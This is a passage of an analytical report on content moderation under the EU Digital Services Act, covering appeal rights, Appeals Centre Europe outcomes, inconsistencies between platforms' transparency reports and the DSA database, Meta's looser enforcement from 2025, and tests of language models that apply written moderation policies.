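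Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must send the complainant a reasoned reply. Under Article 20(6), it must take these decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not leave them entirely to software.

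Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, with or without complaining to the platform first. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement, and the user can still go to court.

The Act requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The database does not include the posts themselves. Platforms must also publish reports on their moderation at least once a year, or twice if they have 45 million or more users in the EU. The reports must include the number of complaints the platform received, the number of decisions it reversed, and the accuracy of its automated tools. The largest platforms must also assess the wider risks of their services, including how well they moderate in different languages.

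### Does a person have to read every complaint?

The Act lets software remove a post with no human involvement and requires people to take part only when someone complains, so the amount of human direction it demands depends largely on Article 20(6). The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argued in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that people must review the complaint-handling system but not each complaint. They stressed the word "supervision" in Article 20(6), which can mean overseeing a process as well as deciding a case. They also relied on recital 58, in the Act's preamble, which calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used".

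The article itself gives more support to the opposite reading. Griffin and Stallman's quotation of Article 20(6) leaves out the words "referred to in paragraph 5", which identify the decisions that staff must supervise. These are the reasoned decisions that a platform sends to complainants about particular items. If a model rejects a complaint that nobody reviews, the decision seems to rest solely on automated means, even if staff tested the model carefully beforehand. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override its clear wording.

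Griffin and Stallman could reply that EU lawmakers could have written a stricter rule, as they did in the Copyright Directive of 2019. That directive makes decisions to remove uploads "subject to human review", while the Digital Services Act requires only supervision. Even so, the stricter reading seems to fit Article 20(6) better. That reading leaves open how much the person must do, and an employee who approves a hundred suggested rejections with one click might satisfy it.

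They also object that there are too many complaints for people to handle. Users contested 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At one minute each, reviewing them all would have taken 2.75 million hours, or about 860 people working 1,600 hours a year for both years. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 4,300 people. That is expensive, but the figure covers all the platforms together, and Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce alone at 15,000. More users might complain if they expected a person to read what they wrote, but the number of complaints so far does not make individual review impossible.

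Their objection about quality is more persuasive. Moderators work fast, for low pay and under close surveillance, and people who check a machine's output tend to defer to it. A longer queue may therefore lead moderators to approve more of the machine's decisions without properly checking them. Even accurate reviews of individual posts can leave the cause of a mistake in place. Meta's reviewers restored the Colombian cartoon about 210 times while it stayed in the bank of forbidden images.

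Griffin and Stallman therefore asked what human review is for. They started from six possible purposes identified by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, and kept those about correcting decisions and making them understandable to users. They rejected dignity as a reason because they did not think that having a badly treated worker on the other side of the world glance at a post gave anyone dignity. They also thought preserving moderators' jobs was a very bad reason, given what the jobs are like.

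They proposed that a smaller and better-paid group of policy experts examine statistically representative samples of decisions. The software would show the experts what triggered each decision, and their corrections would help retrain it. If it mistook news about terrorism for recruitment, for example, an expert could point out the features that separate the two. Where software matches uploads against a collection of reference files, staff would look for faults in how the collection is compiled instead of correcting bad matches one by one. The experts would also move between subjects as risks changed, for instance to political misinformation before a close election. Users who lost a whole account could talk to a person, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts.

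The samples would provide an estimate of how often the platform is wrong, which appeals cannot. The proposal on accounts is also sensible, but it fits awkwardly with their reading of the law, because Article 20 covers a closed account and a hidden comment in the same words. If supervising the system is enough for an appeal over a comment, the article gives the account holder no clear right to a human reviewer either, though a court might find that right in the platform's duty to handle complaints diligently. Some of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board about closed accounts had apparently been denied a human reviewer.

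### Fifty million reversals

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million contested decisions, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. This is hard to reconcile with Douek's prediction that individual appeal rights would be a waste of time. Not all of these reversals are due to the Act, since YouTube and Meta had offered appeals for years before it applied, but the internal complaint systems have clearly helped far more people than the Oversight Board could with 65 decisions a year.

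The Commission's figure does not address Douek's main criticism, which was that correcting a mistake leaves its cause in place. Platforms could have reversed fifty million decisions whether or not they learned from them. The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of error. A platform may reverse a decision because the user has explained a joke that no reviewer could have understood, or because giving way takes less effort than arguing. The Commission did not report the total number of decisions alongside the appeals, so the 30% cannot be converted into a share of all the platforms' decisions.

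In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, and the rest dealt with content reported as illegal. The Act therefore mostly helps users hold companies to rules that the companies wrote. Article 14 requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they apply those rules, which gives users some basis for objecting to a harsh rule. But a complaint under Article 20 is mainly about whether an item broke the rule. Someone like Manny Marotta, whose history post was judged to break Instagram's rule on dangerous organisations, would have a better chance of winning an exception than of changing the rule.

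### What Appeals Centre Europe could see

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Users can submit disputes for free, and the centre judges whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

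The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right. The table shows its decisions for the year. The default figures for each type of dispute are estimates from the Centre's rounded totals.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
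|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Defaults made up 72% of the decisions. Counting them as losses for the platforms would give users an 88% win rate, but that rate would mostly reflect how often platforms failed to send the content.

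Platforms' failure to supply the disputed content is worst in cases about suspended accounts. The Centre asks for the last item that led to the suspension, and platforms often reply that they cannot find it or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account disputes. Douek, Griffin and Stallman all thought that people who lose an account deserve more process than people who lose a post, yet the Centre can do least in account disputes. The 35% overturn rate for accounts is also unreliable, because platforms may find it easier to produce the offending post when the violation was blatant, in which case the Centre has seen suspensions that were better justified than most.

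The overall rate of 59% at which the Centre overturned platforms' decisions depends on who brought the disputes. In about half of the decisions the Centre made after seeing the content, someone had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. Three campaigning organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre saw the content, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of these. Without the three organisations' disputes, the overall rate would have been about 54%. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, most of which involved posts in Slovak. Platforms may well moderate Slovak badly, but digiQ also chose which posts to dispute, and an organisation that knows the rules will tend to choose strong cases.

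At the Appeals Centre, 39% of eligible disputes were requests to remove content and only 16% were requests to restore the user's own posts, while most of the others concerned accounts. At the Oversight Board, by contrast, Douek found that appeals to restore a user's own content outnumbered appeals to remove somebody else's by 20 to 1. The two bodies attract different people, and organised groups have learned to use the Appeals Centre. This is a more likely explanation for the difference than such a large switch by platforms from removing too much to removing too little.

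The campaigning groups use the Centre partly to collect evidence. Their batches of disputes resemble the aggregated claims that Douek proposed. The Centre rules on each post separately and makes no general findings about policy, but it passed examples from these groups to the Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks.

Users gain less from winning than the overturn rates suggest, because platforms can ignore the decision. The Centre decided roughly 700 of the three groups' disputes against the platform and knew of only a handful in which the platform had complied. Some individual users did better. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture that it had wrongly treated as forbidden nudity, and TikTok accepted a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. But TikTok left up a video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to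 say false things about the war in Ukraine, although the Centre had found that the video broke TikTok's rules.

### Why the error rates range from 0.1% to 55%

Meta reported in 2026 that it removed less than 0.1% of content in error. The Appeals Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it examined. Both figures can be accurate because they measure different errors as shares of different totals.

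*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the performance figures that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025 in the reports the Act requires. Facebook put the precision of its automated moderation at 96%, which means 4% of what the software acted on broke no rule.

A single hypothetical platform could produce all of these rates. Suppose its users publish 1 billion posts and it removes 20 million, including 800,000 that broke no rule. One in five users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, for a total of 160,000, and so do 340,000 users whose posts did break a rule. The platform's reviewers restore 150,000 of the wrongly removed posts and mistakenly reject the other 10,000 valid appeals. Then 550 of those 10,000 users, and 450 users whose posts did break a rule, go to an outside body, which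 decides every dispute correctly.

| What is measured | Errors found | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals among all posts | 800,000 | 1 billion posts | 0.08% |
| Wrongful removals among removals | 800,000 | 20 million removals | 4% |
| Reversals on internal appeal | 150,000 | 500,000 appeals | 30% |
| Decisions overturned by the outside body | 550 | 1,000 disputes | 55% |

The rate rises at each step because people with good cases are more likely to continue. Readers can't conclude from the last row that the platform makes the wrong decision half the time, or from the first that hardly anyone has reason to complain.

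The appeal figures also cannot confirm Facebook's 4% because, like YouTube's in 2020, they are consistent with very different error rates. If 4 million of the imaginary platform's removals were wrong and only one in 25 of the wronged users appealed, 20% of removals would be mistakes, but the last two rows of the table would stay the same. Meta's estimate avoids this problem because it comes from a sample, but Meta's reviewers label that sample, and the Appeals Centre might interpret the rules differently.

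Platforms also report recall, the share of violations their software catches. Recall was 73% on Instagram and 52% on Facebook, so Facebook's software missed almost half of violations by the company's own count. The Appeals Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions to leave content up that it reviewed. The two Facebook figures are similar only by coincidence, since recall covers all violations and the overturn rate covers a few hundred disputed posts.

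YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and more than 99.9% for advertisements, yet it reported an overall accuracy of almost 99% for users' content. Most items break no rules, and accuracy counts each one left alone as a correct decision, so on YouTube's figures a tool that removed nothing would have had about the same accuracy.

The Act requires the largest platforms to give such figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram did so in full. X covered seven languages, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. This was progress for Meta, which had refused the Oversight Board's request for classifier results that outsiders could compare across languages. But Arabic is not an official EU language, so the requirement would not reveal a disparity like the one BSR found between Arabic and Hebrew.

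### Two records of the same decisions

Platforms first had to use a common template for their reports covering the second half of 2025. The template's categories match those in the database so that anyone can check the reports against it, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues made this check for eight social media platforms, which filed 630 million statements of reasons in those six months.

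The table compares the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own terms. In principle, the two columns should agree.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
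| YouTube (users' content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported roughly as many moderation actions in their transparency reports as they recorded in the DSA database. YouTube reported about 176 times as many as it recorded, and Snapchat and LinkedIn nearly 30 times as many. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because platforms do not have to file a statement of reasons when they remove spam but may count those removals in their reports. That would not explain why X files statements only about illegal content and omits all enforcement of its own rules, or why Snapchat's database entries showed 1.8 million actions that followed outside notices of illegal content when its report gave fewer than 3,000.

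The records are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their 237 million statements as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all its statements as free of automation, yet recorded acting on almost every item the day the user posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues considered implausible. TikTok was more consistent and recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated.

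Platforms may be using the same terms differently. One company might call a removal fully automated because nobody looked at the post, while another calls it partly automated because people trained the classifier or set its threshold. Trujillo and colleagues recommended that the Commission define the terms more explicitly. Until it does, the database cannot reliably show how many decisions involved a person.

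The Act requires platforms to submit their statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually did so on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it submitted nothing on 36 days. X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period and then worked through its backlog, with a median delay of 30.9 days. A regulator monitoring X's response to a sudden crisis would have had to wait about a month for the evidence.

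X nevertheless received one of the highest scores for its periodic report and the lowest possible score for its database entries. Trujillo and colleagues suspected that separate teams prepare the two. That explanation is more charitable than deliberate concealment, and it fits the erratic errors across platforms. Some errors made a company look less automated, while others served no obvious purpose.

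*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the database, examined 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed during eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described many election measures in their risk assessments, and TikTok had created new automatic ones. The study found no meaningful change in moderation around the vote. YouTube's switch to automated removal in 2020 was visible in a few quarterly totals, so a change of that size would probably have been visible in the database. But platforms could have made smaller adjustments, such as concentrating on false claims about voting, that would not show up in such broad categories.

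The two studies together imply that the eight platforms filed about 198 million statements a month in 2024 and 105 million a month in late 2025. The platforms may have restricted much less content, or fewer of their restrictions may have reached the database. Because the database and the reports differ, outsiders cannot safely treat the fall as evidence of looser moderation.

### Reasons that could fit almost any post

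The database might still be useful if each statement explained why a platform had acted, but a reader usually learns little more than that the user broke the platform's terms. Researchers have usually blamed the platforms for choosing the vaguest option available, but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) argued in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the form platforms fill in is partly at fault.

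On the form, a platform must choose one of seventeen broad categories, three of which are catch-alls. The catch-all for other violations of a platform's terms has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and forbidden goods, although other categories already cover the protection of minors and prohibited products. A platform that removes an advertisement for a banned product can truthfully choose either the catch-all or the prohibited products category, and the form has no guidance on which to prefer. The form also lacks a suitable category for rules that do not concern a harm, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity.

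Ranucci and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4.1, to sort passages from 447 policy documents into the same categories. It chose this catch-all more often than any other category, even though it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak support for their argument, because the person who checked a sample agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all choices. The overlap between the form's categories is better evidence, since anyone can see it by reading the list. Ranucci and colleagues recommended adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule the platform enforced and making other informative fields compulsory too.

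Compulsory fields will not help much if platforms fill them with empty phrases. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 real statements, one each from 25 platforms. The form has a field for explaining why the item broke the rule, but 18 of the statements contained no such explanation in any free text. Most of these only restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. One platform entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted to copying its decision date into the field for the content's date because it did not know the real one. In a better statement, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use.

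Brandes had a language model code the 25 statements and then checked its work himself. The sample shows that platforms can complete the form without explaining anything, and that the database will accept the result. It cannot show what share of all statements lack a proper explanation, because 23 of the 25 dated from a single day and a national marketplace counted as much as Pinterest.

The statement a user receives may be fuller than the public version. For instance, it must tell the user how to appeal, and the database has no field for that. But if the user's copy is equally vague about the reason, the right to complain loses much of its value. A user who learns only that a post broke the terms has to guess what to argue against, and a reviewer who rejects the complaint can repeat the same phrase.

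Even a carefully completed statement would leave out the choices that determine how many mistakes a platform makes. The form records whether software made the decision, but not the post's score or the threshold the company had set. If a platform halved its threshold overnight, the database might show a rise in removals the next day, but not the cause.

Readers also cannot tell from the public record whether a decision was right, because the record leaves out the post. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, proposed checking the statements against the moderated posts, which regulators and approved researchers can request from platforms under Article 40 of the Act. Software would classify the posts, work out what each statement should have contained, and flag any differences for people to investigate. A classifier that made the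 same mistakes as the platform would miss them, so people would also need to judge a random sample of posts. Researchers who had tried to use Article 40 by 2025 had trouble getting data because request forms were hard to find, conditions were restrictive, and platforms' replies were slow and vague.

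## Meta's looser enforcement from January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "over-enforcing our rules" and limiting legitimate political debate, according to WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). YouTube had made roughly the opposite trade in 2020, when the pandemic led it to accept more wrongful removals in order to catch more violations. Meta has since published figures on the results up to mid-2026, and outside groups have counted some of the abuse that stayed up.

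### What Meta changed

Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and narrowed it. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a decision about two posts on transgender people, describes the changes. Meta deleted a ban on claiming that a protected group does not or should not exist. It also began to allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation.

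Some of these changes built on existing practice. Reviewers already had unpublished instructions to allow calls for excluding people from sports because of their gender, and in January 2025 Meta made that exception public. Before then, only Meta's specialists could allow similar calls about bathrooms, and they decided post by post. Now every reviewer has instructions to leave those calls up.

Meta also stopped automatically scanning for less severe violations and would rely more on users to report them, though it kept scanning for illegal and high-severity content, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It still hid bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

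Where software could still remove posts, Meta raised the confidence threshold for removing them, which reduces mistaken removals but leaves more violations up. It sometimes required several layers of review. Meta also audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them.

Finally, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Users there now write and rate Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. Fact-checkers still work with Meta in other countries, and the news agency AFP does so in 26 languages, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta's figures for precision and prevalence don't show whether this change worked, because they concern posts that break its rules, and many false claims don't break them. The Oversight Board asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking, especially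 where false rumours could endanger the public.

### Who decided

Meta normally takes months to change a policy and invites employees, civic leaders and others to comment. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, worked out the January 2025 changes in six weeks with no more than a dozen close advisers, according to a *New York Times* account reprinted by the Deccan Herald. Most of the policy staff who usually comment on major revisions had no chance to. Zuckerberg had visited Donald Trump, then president-elect, shortly before working out the changes. He denied trying to appease the new administration but said the election had influenced his thinking.

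Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, told Fortune (2025) that Meta's revision of its hate speech standard "came as a surprise to us". In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta would ordinarily have examined the effects on human rights through its Policy Product Forum and consulted the people affected, but it had published nothing to show that it had done so. The Board asked Meta to assess the effects, including whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis.

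In a June 2025 update to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and had considered that users could still report harmful posts. The update did not include the assessment, and Meta promised only to study whether it could do what the Board asked. Zuckerberg and his advisers clearly controlled the policy, but the Board complained that they had left out the people who might have told them what its effects would be.

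### Meta's case and its results

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, not counting its actions against large spam attacks, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Even at three million removals a day, that would mean 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes daily, which is a good reason to change how it moderated content.

Some outsiders agreed. Inserra (2025), who works on free expression at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the changes praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes automated flagging caused, and mentioned reports that the company had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF hoped Meta would relax its restrictions uniformly, not only on divisive topics in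 US politics. Gay and transgender users could therefore gain from fewer wrongful removals but also lose from the narrower rules on abuse.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. For the third quarter, Meta began publishing worldwide precision instead, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

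These figures do not form a single series. The only estimate from before the change is the rough one for December 2024. The third-quarter result of about one mistake in ten removals is at the better end of that range, so precision may have risen from 80% to 90% or hardly changed. The clearest improvement is on Instagram, where in less than a year mistakes fell from about 13 in every 100 removals to 8.

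### From precision to the number of mistakes

Meta's precision figures come from a relabelled sample of removals and cover most of its enforcement actions. When a category has too few samples for a reliable estimate, Meta uses the precision of a broader category.

Meta's third-quarter report counted upwards of 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, as Hannah Nightingale wrote in the *Post Millennial*. Those counts make it possible to estimate how much Meta removed:

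removals ≈ false positives ÷ (1 − precision)

Dividing wrongful removals by the error rate gives about 365 million total removals in the quarter on Facebook (36.5 million at 10%) and about 125 million on Instagram (16.2 million at 13%). The true totals are probably somewhat higher, because Meta gave precision as "more than" 90% and 87%, so the error rates were probably somewhat lower. After most of a year spent reducing wrongful removals, Meta made about 53 million of them across the two platforms in 92 days, or some 570,000 a day.

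Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is a very loose limit because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. If they posted 200 billion, Meta could have made more than three times as many mistakes and still stayed below 0.1%.

Because so many removals are of spam, the average precision can hide low precision in other policy areas. If 300 million of Facebook's 365 million removals were spam and 5% of those were wrong, the other 65 million would have to include 21.5 million mistakes, or about one in three, to produce the same average. Meta's separate figures for each policy area would be more useful.

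In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Nobody had chosen to remove the posts, just as nobody in charge had chosen to hide the Al-Aqsa hashtag in 2021. Meta did not say in its announcement how long the period lasted or whether it had restored the posts. At the third quarter's rate, a week of doubled mistakes would have added about four million wrongful removals. That would have raised the quarter's total by less than 8%, so a bad week can be hard to see in a quarterly figure.

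### Better judgement or less enforcement?

A platform that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if its software is no more accurate. Social Media Today raised this objection to Meta's third-quarter report and noted that the company was finding less bullying before users reported it. Removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, had fallen by as much as 50% in early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States halved that quarter, as would happen if removals halved and precision stayed the same.

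The later reduction of more than 75% probably required something more, but Meta could have achieved it by giving up the removals it was least sure of. If it used to remove 100 posts of some kind, 15 of them wrongly, and then cut removals by half and mistakes by three-quarters, it would now remove 50 posts, about 4 of them wrongly. Precision would rise from 85% to more than 92%, and about 11 innocent posts it would once have removed would stay up. So would about 39 violations, or between three and four for every innocent post spared. That may be worthwhile if the 39 are trivial, as Kaplan's argument implies, but precision does not measure how serious they are.

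Meta leaves recall out of these reports, so they don't show how many violations it now misses. Its EU reports for the second half of 2025 do include recall figures, but without comparable figures here from before the change, they cannot show whether recall fell. Soon after the announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, estimated that the changes could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year. NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* quotes Yaël Eisenstat, a policy researcher at the university, as saying that "we have no true idea" how much dangerous content platforms act on.

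Narrower rules can also improve the figures, because the people who label Meta's samples judge them by Meta's own policies. Once Meta permits a kind of insult, posts containing it no longer count toward prevalence, however many people see them. If reviewers had often disagreed about such posts, precision would probably rise too, because the sample would include fewer doubtful removals.

The labellers also use the same rulebook as the reviewers whose decisions they check, and may misread it in the same way. If they recognised every real violation but also approved half of the mistaken removals, a true precision of 80% would be measured as 90%. There is no evidence that Meta's labellers are that lenient. But the company has repeatedly attributed changes in prevalence to changes in how it measures or labels violations, so labelling can affect the results. If labellers learned to recognise more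 violations, measured prevalence would rise, and so would measured precision if they also label the precision samples. An outside group could find out how much of Instagram's improvement is real by labelling its own sample of removals.

### Violent content on Facebook

Meta's reports say that prevalence stayed about the same in most policy areas. The largest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

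| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | A further rise | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected labelling |
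| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

In each report, Meta presented the latest change as an exception to a stable picture. But over a year and a half, the measured share of views roughly tripled, from six or seven in every 10,000 to about twenty. Events and new labelling each account for an unknown part of the increase. Meta had also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence, so the 2026 figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Meta could separate these effects by labelling one set of old posts under both the old and the new procedures.

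Meta acknowledged that its effort to reduce mistakes had let more violent content through, at least in the spring of 2025. It then took steps to limit the increase, including improving its enforcement guidance. Other categories rose less or fell. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, after Meta began using language models to find posts it had been missing.

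### Abuse of members of Congress

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Safety Off*, published in June 2026. *Safety Off* collected nearly 8 million comments, from the six months before and after Meta's changes, on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It then used an AI system to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules.

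| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times |

The researchers judged both periods by the current rules, so the rise cannot be due to insults that Meta has since permitted. The AI system identified only probable violations, so the exact counts are doubtful. But if its mistakes inflated the counts for both periods by the same proportion, the relative increases would be unaffected.

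It is harder to tell how much of the rise Meta's looser enforcement caused. The researchers could count only comments that Meta had not removed by the time they collected them, so their figures depend on both how many people wrote and how many Meta removed. Meta's proactive enforcement fell by roughly half after the changes. If people wrote the same number of threats in both periods and Meta removed half the share it used to, the number left up would have quadrupled only if Meta had previously removed about 86% of them. If it had previously removed 50%, the number left up would have grown by only half. So unless Meta used to remove a very large share of threats, or cut enforcement much further for these comments, people probably also wrote more of them. The second period included the start of a new presidency, and Meta had also begun putting more political content in people's feeds, a separate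 decision from removing less. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the researchers pointed to both the additional political content and the looser rules.

Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both claims can be true, because comments on 100 politicians' posts account for so few of all views on Facebook that abuse of these politicians could quadruple without visibly changing prevalence. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments that the report cited, and many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke even its relaxed rules.

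An earlier study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar jump. Antisemitic Facebook comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress rose from an average of 6.5 a day to nearly 30, according to The Jerusalem Post. The rise began on 4 February, four weeks after Meta's announcement, so it could reflect a delay in carrying out the changes or a reaction to something in the news.

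The ADL also tested the user reports on which Meta now relies more heavily. In January and February 2026, its researchers reported hateful and extremist content on Instagram, and the platform removed 7% of it, according to Israel National News. There is no comparable test from before 2025, and some of the posts may not have broken Meta's rules. But if at least a quarter of the reported posts did, Instagram left up more than two-thirds of the reported violations.

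## Tests of language models that apply a written policy

A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples and is never given the safety policy itself (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A language model can instead take the written policy as its instructions and judge each post against them. This method is called policy-as-prompt, after the 2025 paper *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues). If it works, policy writers control individual decisions much more directly than before.

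### One edit and two posts

Suppose a platform has the rule "Remove posts that offer prescription medicines for sale." A user writes, "I have half a box of antibiotics left over. Free to anyone who needs them." The user isn't selling anything, so a model that follows the text should leave the post up. The policy team then decides that giveaways are dangerous too, and changes the rule to "Remove posts that offer to supply prescription medicines, whether or not for money." The same model should now remove the post.

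With policy-as-prompt, an edit to the written policy can change the decision on the next post. To make the same change to a classifier, the team would have to find giveaways among its training examples, relabel them as violations, collect more, retrain the model and choose a threshold again.

The edit can also change decisions that the team never considered. For example, the new rule would cover a charity's announcement that its clinic hands out free inhalers, because the charity is offering to supply a prescription medicine. Someone labelling thousands of examples might have come across such an announcement and asked how to label it. Palla and colleagues point out that a large set of labelled examples can average out individual misunderstandings, whereas a prompt has to convey every nuance by itself.

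### Models built to take a policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and use to apply a written policy. A developer supplies the policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy about cheating, and a review site could write one about fake reviews.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models from which OpenAI built them. The strict scoring makes all these figures look low. If the test used five policies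 and mistakes under each were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. For its own products, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that a similar internal model will check. Even so, this checking has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some product launches.

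Selecting content in this way limits the effect of editing a rule. If the first classifier has learned to detect prices and payment details, it may never pass on the post about free antibiotics, in which case the new wording will make no difference. People still have to choose examples and a threshold for that first classifier.

Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's first rulebook, helped develop a smaller model of this kind. In Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he argues that language models can do the core work of moderation, reading a policy document and following its rules, more consistently than people can. At Facebook he had noticed that even expert employees often disagreed about what counted as child sexual abuse material. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) report that they trained their model to interpret policies instead of memorising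 one, and that it matched or beat leading models in seven areas of harm though it was 1% of their size.

### Do decisions follow the text?

A model may have learned its own idea of what to remove before anyone gives it a policy. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested whether a policy could override this in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model was first asked to remove or allow 500 posts with no rule to follow. People had labelled 150 of the posts hateful, 200 only offensive and 150 neither. The researchers then added either a looser rule, which banned only explicit dehumanisation, or a stricter one, which banned anything that might offend.

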